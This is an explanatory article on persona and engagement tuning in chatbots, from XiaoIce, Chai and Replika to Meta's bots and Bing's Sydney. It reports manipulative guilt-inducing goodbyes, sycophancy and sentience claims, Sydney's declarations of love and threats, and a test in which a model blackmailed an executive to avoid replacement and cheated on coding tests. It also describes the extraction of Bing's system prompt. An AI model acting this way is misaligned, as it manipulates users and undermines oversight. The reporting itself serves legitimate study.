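# Persona and engagement tuning in deployed chatbots, and their emotionally intense or unsettling output

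## What persona and engagement tuning are

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that generates text a fragment at a time. The companies that offer them give each one a persona, a consistent character with a name, a tone, opinions and a way of relating to the user. Persona tuning shapes that character through training, written instructions and product design. Engagement tuning adjusts the same product so that people talk for longer or come back more often. The two overlap a good deal, because warmth, flattery and remembering details of someone's life are part of a persona and also give people reasons to keep talking.

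Persona and engagement tuning became a safety concern because some chatbots produced declarations of love, threats, expressions of despair, claims to be alive and endorsements of users' delusions. They did so in open-ended mode, meaning conversation with no set task and few limits on topic or length. Some of this output came from companion apps, which companies sell mainly for friendship, romance or role-play with an artificial character, and some came from general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

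Many people use chatbots for company, but measures of how common this is differ depending on whether they count people or messages. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). These respondents also reported more loneliness than the others, but the survey doesn't show which came first. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The two figures are compatible because someone who uses AI as a companion may still send most of their messages about other things, such as work, and the ChatGPT figure excludes companion apps.

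### How a model acquires a persona

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model learns to output a probability distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far). This objective doesn't specify a character, but predicting human writing well requires some grasp of who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model must keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

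*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because their values are the same in both. On this view, a base model, which has only been pretrained, can imitate a vast number of speakers and has no settled manner of its own.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two simple steps for turning a language model into a chatbot. Software alternates the user's text with the model's, and an opening passage introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation of such a script is a helpful reply. Companies then train the model further so that its manner no longer depends on the script alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*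 (2025) outlines the company's own training sequence, which starts with supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on ideal replies written by people or earlier models and picks up their register.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like it. Persona tuning and engagement tuning overlap most directly in that last signal, because rewarding approval strengthens whatever traits win it, whether or not anybody wrote them into a specification. One such trait is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI thinks a reward based on thumbs-up ratings probably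 contributed to sycophancy in a ChatGPT update of April 2025.

How much of the persona do these later stages create? Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for an answer in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model whose developers publish snapshots from throughout its training. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) they had the model write passages that showed the trait and passages that showed its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

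v = (mean activity with the trait) − (mean activity with its opposite)

A "persona vector" is a direction in the model's internal numerical state that is associated with a trait. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs, a technique called activation steering, should bring out more of the trait. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humour stayed weak almost to the end. Vectors from those early snapshots of the model still steered the finished chat model. Fine-tuning on example replies reduced only impoliteness. The next stage, in which developers train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, reduced evil and sycophancy.

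Moskvoretskii and colleagues sum this up as "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume", which seems a little strong. Their experiments show, in two small models, that the directions exist early and that later training does not erase them. But the character a user meets by default still depends on how strongly post-training leaves each trait expressed. A trait can therefore be weak in the finished product and still be brought out.

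Three further layers act after training, while the chatbot is in use. One is the system prompt, a set of developer instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that users normally do not see. Changing it can change the persona immediately, without retraining. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders, including "Vibrancy", "Neuroticism" and "Subservience". With every message, their software wrote the slider positions into the prompt and described the behaviour each position called for. The underlying model, GPT-4.1, stayed the same throughout.

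A memory feature stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones, so the character seems to know the user. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it does so broadly.

The conversation itself also shapes the persona. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and a few lines of system prompt can end up as a small fraction of that text. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the dialogue gradually extends or overwrites the original description of the character, and that a user may bring this about "deliberately or unwittingly". Researchers call the resulting movement away from the intended persona "persona drift". Some users cause it deliberately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a person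 who asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality against the company's safeguards, then pasted that text into one new conversation after another, in effect using it as a private system prompt.

### Engagement metrics and what they miss

An engagement metric is any measure of use. Common ones are session length, messages per session, words typed and the number of people active on a given day. Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a set number of days. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 200 of them are still using it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 20%. The loss of the other 800 is called churn. Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which grow with use, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

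A metric can influence a persona without anyone intending it to. A company may use the metric as a reward signal in training. It may also run an A/B test, which compares two versions of a model on small groups of users, and release the version that scores better. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests.

Session length and message counts don't distinguish a user who enjoys a conversation from one who feels pressured to stay. Suppose Maya and Tom each spend 50 minutes with a companion app one evening and send 60 messages. Maya writes a detective story with her character, finishes the chapter and closes the app pleased. Tom types goodnight after 20 minutes, but the character replies that the evenings are so empty without him, and he stays to be kind. When he tries again at 35 minutes, it mentions a secret it has been meaning to share. He leaves at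 50 minutes, irritated. The company records the same session length and message count for both. Even if Tom returned the next day, that wouldn't show he had enjoyed the session, since people also come back out of habit or guilt. To tell the two apart, the company would have to ask them, or at least record when each first tried to leave.

Tom's evening is invented, but experiments support the mechanism. De Freitas and colleagues ran chats with 3,300 US adults in which the chatbot answered a goodbye either neutrally or with a manipulative line. The manipulative lines raised engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times, though the baseline was presumably small, since most people who say goodbye then leave. Anger and curiosity accounted for the extra time, and enjoyment did not. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A tactic can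 therefore lengthen a session and damage retention, although saying you would quit is weaker evidence than quitting.

### Kinds of unsettling output

Emotionally intense output takes several forms, which often occur together. In declared love, the chatbot professes romantic attachment to the user. Hostility covers insults and threats. Despair covers hopelessness, panic and self-reproach, and it can appear in mundane settings. Marks and colleagues mention Google's Gemini models expressing extreme distress over difficult programming tasks. In claims of sentience, the chatbot describes itself as conscious or alive. In grandiose validation, it tells users that they have made a historic discovery or have a special mission. In guilt at parting, it makes users feel guilty for leaving, which is how it kept Tom in the conversation.

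The best evidence on how these combine comes from Moore and colleagues, who collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A separate language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 80% of their messages showed markers of sycophancy. One chatbot told a user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Declarations of affection tended to appear near claims of sentience, and conversations tended to continue for substantially longer after such messages. It is unclear from the logs whether these messages prolong conversations or long conversations make them more likely. The percentages also come only from people whose conversations went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter this behaviour.

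De Freitas and colleagues measured how often six popular companion apps used guilt or other manipulation when a user said goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified each reply. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of replies used a manipulative tactic, such as "You're leaving already?" or a hint at something the user would miss.

How to interpret emotionally intense or unsettling output depends largely on who asked for it. If a user asks a chatbot to play a jealous vampire lover and start a quarrel, the result is role-play, which is conversation in which the model speaks as a character that the user or the company has chosen. The quarrel may still do harm, but it is not a sign of a malfunction. The case is different when a user asks for a bug fix and gets a page of self-loathing, because the user didn't request it. In some cases,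 apparently neither the user nor the company asked for emotional output. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, know of nothing in the training of the company's Claude models that would directly reward expressions of emotion.

Some output falls between these cases because the company wanted it and the user did not. Replies that make users feel guilty for leaving may belong here, but the audit of farewells recorded only replies, so it could not distinguish a needy character that a company designed from a habit that the model acquired in training. Long conversations make it harder to tell what the user wanted, because a person who agreed to a flirtatious game at the start has not obviously agreed to what the character is saying four hundred messages later. A screenshot of the final exchange seldom shows whether the user or the chatbot led the conversation there.

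### The role-play account

Shanahan and colleagues explain a chatbot's "I love you" as role-play, an account that much later work builds on. They use the term more broadly than companion apps do, treating every reply as a character's speech, even when the character is the polite default assistant. The model continues a text in which one participant is a character, and it draws on the novels, screenplays, interviews and forum posts in its training data for what such a character would say next. Fiction has many rejected lovers and many machines that turn on people to save themselves, so a conversation that begins to resemble one of those stories is likely to continue with the rejected lover's speech or the rogue machine's.

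The model also doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last message, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never chosen a single object. (A model that first writes hidden notes could record its choice there, and many current models write such notes.) On this account, characters work the same way. Many fit the text so far, and each new line rules some out.

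A chatbot's emotional language is therefore evidence of which character the conversation has called up, and does not by itself show feeling. The same is true of denials, though people notice this less often. A chatbot's calm statement that it has no inner life also fits its character, and fine-tuning has usually encouraged it.

A chatbot that is only playing a role can still cause harm. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a user tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was role-playing. They also limit their argument to base models and call the effect of reinforcement learning on it "unclear". This is a serious gap because every major chatbot has gone through such training.

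Marks and colleagues argue that training after pretraining mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can already simulate. They are unsure whether that character explains everything a chatbot does. One possibility they consider is that a company that trained a model to maximise engagement might end up with a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one of them holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as though it aimed to keep people online, even though none of the characters had that aim, so studying the characters' apparent motives would not reveal it.

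Whether chatbots feel anything also remains open. Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no-one at home", but their argument supports only the weaker claim that a chatbot's testimony is poor evidence either way. Researchers have since looked inside the model instead. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. The patterns originate in pretraining, and when the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, much as the role-play account would predict.

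These patterns also affect what the model does. In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid replacement, it did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Anthropic adds that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything". But the experiments do show that the model's wording is an unreliable guide to these patterns. In some programming tests, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, while its text stayed composed and methodical.

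## 2014 to 2025: Companion and character apps trained to keep people talking

ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, used hand-written rules to imitate a human conversation partner. Like other early chatbots, it worked well only within narrow limits. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) contrasts these programs with social chatbots, which companies build to meet people's needs for communication, affection and belonging. The paper names Microsoft's XiaoIce as the most widely deployed social chatbot.

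### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China on 29 May 2014 and later took it to Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia. Open-ended conversation has no task to complete, so its developers could not measure a success rate. Instead, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, explain, they made an engagement metric the goal of the whole system. They called it conversation-turns per session, or CPS:

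CPS = total number of turns ÷ number of sessions

A turn is one message from the user together with the reply. The team knew that a chatbot can easily gain turns with a reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which often draws another message. But few people return to a chatbot that keeps saying this, so the team averaged CPS over one to six months. They also added functions such as weather reports and song requests. These shorten a session by handling the user's request quickly, but the team expected them to bring people back.

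To design XiaoIce's persona for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, its developers collected conversations from millions of users and labelled each user "desired" or not, depending on whether their messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the developers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is always "reliable, sympathetic, affectionate" and funny. The labels measured how well users behaved in chats, not whether other people would like to talk to them.

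An "empathetic computing" module fits each reply to the user and to this persona. It first rewrites the user's message so it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. Classifiers then label the message's topic, intent and emotion, and the module adds stored details about the user, such as age and interests. It uses all this to label the planned reply with a topic, a tone, and XiaoIce's own supposed age and tastes. The system then retrieves or generates candidate replies and ranks them using these labels. By 2018, 70% of the replies came from XiaoIce's own earlier conversations.

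Another component detects signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "go on", and changes the subject. It added 0.5 turns per session in a one-month test. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "Okay, I am going to bed". XiaoIce answers that it is going to dream of its favourite singer, and a few messages later it plays the user one of his songs.

Average CPS rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in August 2016. It was still 23 in July 2018, when the number of active users had grown from 150 million to 660 million, although "active" here means only that someone had subscribed. In the team's own user study, conversations between humans averaged 9 turns. The evidence for the empathy module is weaker. In an A/B test on the social network Weibo, the module did not significantly change CPS. Active users there grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, which the team credits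 to the module, but publicity around the new version could also have contributed.

The longest text conversation with XiaoIce lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, over 7,151 turns. The team set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health, and worried that a persona more perfect than any real person might leave people addicted. They also wrote that users should never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. XiaoIce's replies did not always meet that standard. In a conversation the team presents as a success, a new user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it replies, "you'll know it after chatting with me more".

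### Chai's engagement reward

XiaoIce's developers used CPS to judge changes they had designed themselves. Chai Research, which runs a companion app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, instead trained a model to predict engagement for each reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes the method. The chatbot, GPT-J 6B, is tiny by 2026 standards, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still an unusually open account of how a company can turn users' behaviour into a reward signal.

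The team first fine-tuned the chatbot on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They then needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so they based the labels on what users did. Under the continuation label, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, usually one or two. Under the regeneration label, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed the button for a different reply. Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and the team tried using these ratings as labels.

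From a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, they trained a reward model, a separate and much smaller network that estimates how likely a reply is to engage the user:

R(reply) = P(engaging | reply, conversation so far)

When a user writes, the chatbot generates four candidate replies, and the app sends the one that the reward model scores highest. This method leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. The team saw it as a step towards reinforcement learning, which would change the parameters.

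Suppose Lena has been chatting with a character called Aldo, a lighthouse keeper. She writes that work was awful and that she should probably sleep. The reward model estimates the chance that she will send two more messages without asking for a different reply. The candidates and their scores, all invented, might look like this:

| Candidate reply from Aldo | Score |
|---|---|
| "Work can be stressful. Rest is important." | 0.31 |
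| "Then sleep. Tomorrow will be easier, and I'll keep the lamp lit." | 0.44 |
| "I'm sorry. What happened?" | 0.68 |
| "Sleep, yes. Though something washed up tonight with your name on it." | 0.83 |

The app sends the fourth reply because its reward model has learned from earlier conversations that people tend to answer messages of this kind. The reply that would let Lena sleep scores low because it gives her no reason to write back. Nobody at the company decided to keep her awake. Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what the high-scoring replies had in common, so it is unknown whether Chai's reward model really favoured messages like the fourth reply.

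The team ran A/B tests of the chatbot with and without a reward model. A reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened the average conversation by 51% with the continuation label and by 21% with the regeneration label. The gains of up to 70% in the paper's abstract exceed the results described in the text, and a few numbers in the paper are still placeholders. The exact sizes therefore deserve some caution, but the direction of the effect was consistent across many tests.

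A longer test followed new users for thirty days. It compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to regenerate barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by twice as much. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the one between 24.7% and 30.3% may not be. Irvine and colleagues had assumed that captivating replies produce both longer conversations and more return visits. Their results suggest that these are partly separate effects, and that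 a company that optimises for one can miss much of the other.

Conversation length also depended on factors other than what the chatbot wrote. When the team added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

On 25 October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% of them, or about 530, had more than 5,000. A few conversations that long can skew the mean conversation length, so the team calculated it only from conversations of up to 100 messages. This was a reasonable statistical choice, but it meant that the main measure of success left out the people most absorbed in the app.

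Chai published a follow-up in January 2024. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) proposes a blend of smaller chat models as a cheaper alternative to one very large model. Chai's researchers concede there that retention "may not perfectly align" with what they really want to measure. They add the average time spent per visiting user, on the grounds that good conversations hold people for longer, and model its decline over time as

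E(t) = αt^γ

where α sets the starting level and γ sets how fast engagement falls away. Comparing α and γ for two chatbots shows whether one of them holds people better at first or for longer. But the thirty-day test of 2023 had already given some reason to doubt that holding people for longer is a sign of quality.

### Character.AI's user-written characters

Users write the characters on Character.AI, a platform established in 2021. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) lists the parts they fill in: a name, a short description that works like a subtitle, a greeting, a long description, and a "definition" for further detail. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) explains that these texts prompt the platform's language model to play the character. A user might create Prince Marek, describe him as proud and jealous, and give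 him the greeting "You're late. Who were you with?" Each new conversation with Marek would open with that line, which sets the tone for both the model and the person reading it.

Authors can publish their characters for anyone to talk to. The platform has more than 10 million characters, many taken from films and games. It had attracted over 20 million users by 2025, according to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026).

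This arrangement makes it harder to say who is responsible for a persona. Marek is possessive because a user wrote him that way, and if he becomes popular, it is partly because other users enjoy his possessiveness. But the company supplies the model that plays him and the features that bring people back. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes one such feature, in which new characters email users to draw them into more conversations. It also cites reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on the platform, and criticises the company's weak enforcement of its age limits. Character.AI has since faced lawsuits over harm to young users.

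Less is known about how Character.AI tuned its underlying model, so it is unclear whether the company ever used a reward like Chai's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by a team that worked on a rival product at Meta, describes the development of conversational models as "largely opaque" and mentions Character.AI, Chai and Replika as examples of how popular such products have become.

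### Meta's persona bots

Meta's documented method resembles Chai's on a larger scale. Meta's AI Studio lets people create characters and share them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Nie and colleagues developed seven versions of the model behind these characters, which is based on Meta's Llama 3.1, before the public launch on 29 July 2024, and eight more by April 2025. Their stated goal was to increase engagement.

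The main reward signal came from trained annotators, who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. From these choices the team fitted a score r for each reply, so that

P(annotators prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, annotators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning on these scores changed the chatbot itself, unlike Chai's 2023 method. Meta's training scored one reply at a time, with the earlier messages fixed, so it did not directly account for how a reply might affect the conversation twenty messages later.

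The team also trained models to predict what users would do, such as write again within ten minutes or react with a heart. These signals proved noisy, and the team kept only the predictions of whether a user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It used these two predictions to select examples for fine-tuning.

Meta tested each new version against the previous one for seven days. It measured the breadth of engagement, roughly the share of days on which a user was active, and its depth, the amount of use per active user. Seven of the eight versions after launch raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

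Version 12 was the exception, as its depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. On conversations from real users, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. Training had produced replies that scored well without holding people's attention. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

This safeguard protects the engagement metric from errors in the reward model, but it doesn't protect users from staying longer than they wanted to. Meta uses classifiers and human reviewers to block unsafe characters and messages. But none of the production metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures dependence or regret, and several of them exist to catch replies that are preachy or too quick to refuse. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether people are still chatting after a month, which is when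 Chai's continuation and regeneration labels gave different results.

Meta also tried having its characters write first. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on "Project Omni", in which Meta and the data-labelling company Alignerr were training AI Studio characters to send unprompted messages. The aim was to re-engage users and improve retention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). The Decoder reports that a character could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. If the user didn't answer, the character would not try again, according to Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend*, which gives "Hope you're having a harmonious day!" as the start of a typical message. Meta said at the time that it was testing the feature.

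With those limits, the feature is less intrusive than many apps' notifications. Unlike those notifications, though, its messages can refer to earlier conversations and come from a character the user knows, so ignoring one may feel more like ignoring a friend than dismissing a reminder.

### Replika without erotic role-play

Once people are attached to a persona, a company can also hurt them by changing it. Luka's companion app, Replika, gives each user a single companion. Paying subscribers could choose the relationship, such as friend, partner or spouse, and engage in erotic role-play. Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

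On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users described "sexual rejection" and "heartbreak", and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companions.

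De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured how attached users were and how they reacted to the change. In a survey, 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. Another 120 users imagined losing various things for good. They rated their mourning for Replika at 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected losing Replika to be about as disappointing as losing a favourite app, rating both at about 75, but they also expected to grieve for Replika. The researchers recruited from Replika's online communities, so these figures describe committed users.

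De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 to measure the reaction to the removal. Before it, the forums averaged 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards they averaged 60 positive and 141 negative, and negative posts stayed unusually common for nearly a month. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused it.

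*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total after the update, a fivefold increase from a very low base. If the percentages refer to the same 12,793 posts, there were about 4 such posts before the update and 63 after it. Reddit posts also can't show how many users became ill, or how those who never posted felt.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to a break in the companion's identity. They think people felt that the character they knew had gone and that something else was answering in its place. In support of this reading, some users without a subscription, who had never had access to erotic role-play, seem to have been affected too, since people reported that their companion's whole personality had changed.

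*Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, in which users attached to Replika felt that it had needs and emotions they had to attend to. This sense of duty makes it harder to end a conversation.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a signal that they are about to leave. In their study of farewells, De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and in more than half of those with the most messages.

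Their audit collected 200 farewells from each of the six apps. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish and represents 374 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. Including Flourish would lower the share to 31%.

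Some reports of the study give 43% instead. That number may come from an earlier draft, since the share is 37.4% in the later version's results but still "nearly half" in its closing discussion.

Some of the manipulative lines may have come from how the characters were written. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters. Users write these characters, at least on Character.AI, so a clingy goodbye may reflect what one user considers romantic. Chai's result also fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that rewarding longer conversations leads to manipulative goodbyes. Chai had published an engagement reward, yet it had the lowest share of manipulative goodbyes of the five, although its system may have changed a good deal since 2023.

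The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and then tested five of them in experiments, using lines from the real apps:

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
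| Suggests that leaving hurts the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses for an answer ("Wait, what? You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restrains the user ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

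The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The figures for messages come from an experiment with 1,161 people, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with one of the lines in the table, and the participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

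The increase of up to 14 times comes from the hint, which raised the average from 0.23 messages to 3.60. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16, an increase of less than a minute and a half. Still, all five tactics increased the number of messages and words and the time spent.

Curiosity explained the hint's effect. With the other tactics, anger helped explain why participants sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer, which fits people retorting quickly and then leaving. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt explained none of the effects, perhaps because no one had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes.

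The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, which means that much of the extra engagement consisted of people trying to leave. To be polite, 43% of people softened their replies, and one person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

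To measure the risk to companies, the researchers showed 1,137 other people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked how they would respond. Lines that restrained the user or suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot made people much more likely to say they would quit, warn others or hold the company liable. Pressing for an answer also made people more likely to say they would quit. The hint and the suggestion that the user was leaving too soon did not.

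The tactic that kept people longest therefore did the company no measurable harm, even though people recognised it as manipulative when asked. A company that monitored cancellations and complaints might well drop the possessive lines and keep the hint. But each tactic was tested with a single sentence, and the participants who rated the imaginary app had only read about it. People who hear such lines every evening from a companion they have known for a year may react differently.

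## February 2023: Bing's chatbot calls itself Sydney

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft marketed it as a "copilot for the web", not as a friend or partner. Over the next nine days, the chatbot declared love for one journalist, compared another to Hitler, and threatened people who had published its instructions. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges each.

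### How Microsoft set it up

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI shared its next language model with Microsoft. *Building the New Bing*, by Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, calls that model "much more powerful than GPT-3.5", which ran ChatGPT at the time. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new model was an early version of GPT-4.

A system named Prometheus connected the model to Bing's search index. When a user sent a message, Prometheus ran a series of searches, and the model composed its answer from the results and the conversation so far. Microsoft wanted this to make answers more accurate and up to date, but it also let the chatbot find what people had posted about it that week.

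The name Sydney was older than the model. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson's statement that it was the code name of a chat feature the company began testing in India in late 2020. The chatbot's system prompt still used the name and included an instruction not to reveal it. Within days of the launch, two students, Kevin Liu at Stanford and Marvin von Hagen in Munich, got the chatbot to print its rules, and von Hagen posted them on Twitter. Microsoft confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine. They were probably incomplete, since Mikhail Parakhin, an executive who worked on Bing, indicated that the full prompt also contained sample dialogues.

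For the first ten days, conversations had no firm limit on length. A separate filter checked the output and sometimes deleted a message while the chatbot was still writing it.

### What the users had asked

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. He described the experience in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) and published the whole transcript, which makes this the easiest of the exchanges to check. He sent 61 messages. The first 14 were about the chatbot's rules, its wishes and what stressed it. Most of its replies to these were cheerful, although it wrote that rude requests made it "feel sad and angry".

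In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a personality that people repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like. It summarised Jung from a web search and added that it was "just a chat mode", though perhaps it had a shadow self too. Roose then asked it to "tap into that feeling" and be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot agreed but warned that "this is not the real me", a caveat most retellings leave out. It wrote a speech that included "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive".

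Roose next asked which destructive acts would satisfy this shadow self. The filter deleted the first answer. When he rephrased the question as a hypothetical, the chatbot listed acts such as wiping Bing's databases and scamming users. He kept pressing, and it called him "pushy or manipulative" and asked him to leave it alone. The conversation became friendly again, and the chatbot invented stories about its supposed friends at Microsoft.

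Much later, in message 42, Roose wrote "i trust you and i like you!", and the chatbot offered to tell him a secret. He asked for one it had never told anyone. In its forty-fourth reply it wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." It spent most of the remaining conversation on this, insisting that Roose didn't love his wife and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. Roose tried to talk about films, then programming languages, then garden rakes. The chatbot answered the question about rakes with a page of ordinary shopping advice, but two messages later it was again asking him to love it.

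In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that the chatbot became defensive after "just a handful of questions" about its factual errors, and more hostile each time he asked it to explain itself. It denied the errors, accused him of lying, compared him to Hitler and called him "one of the most evil and worst people in history". It also insulted his height, face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. When the agency later asked the chatbot for comment, it said it did not recall the conversation and that the comparison with Hitler sounded "very extreme and unlikely".

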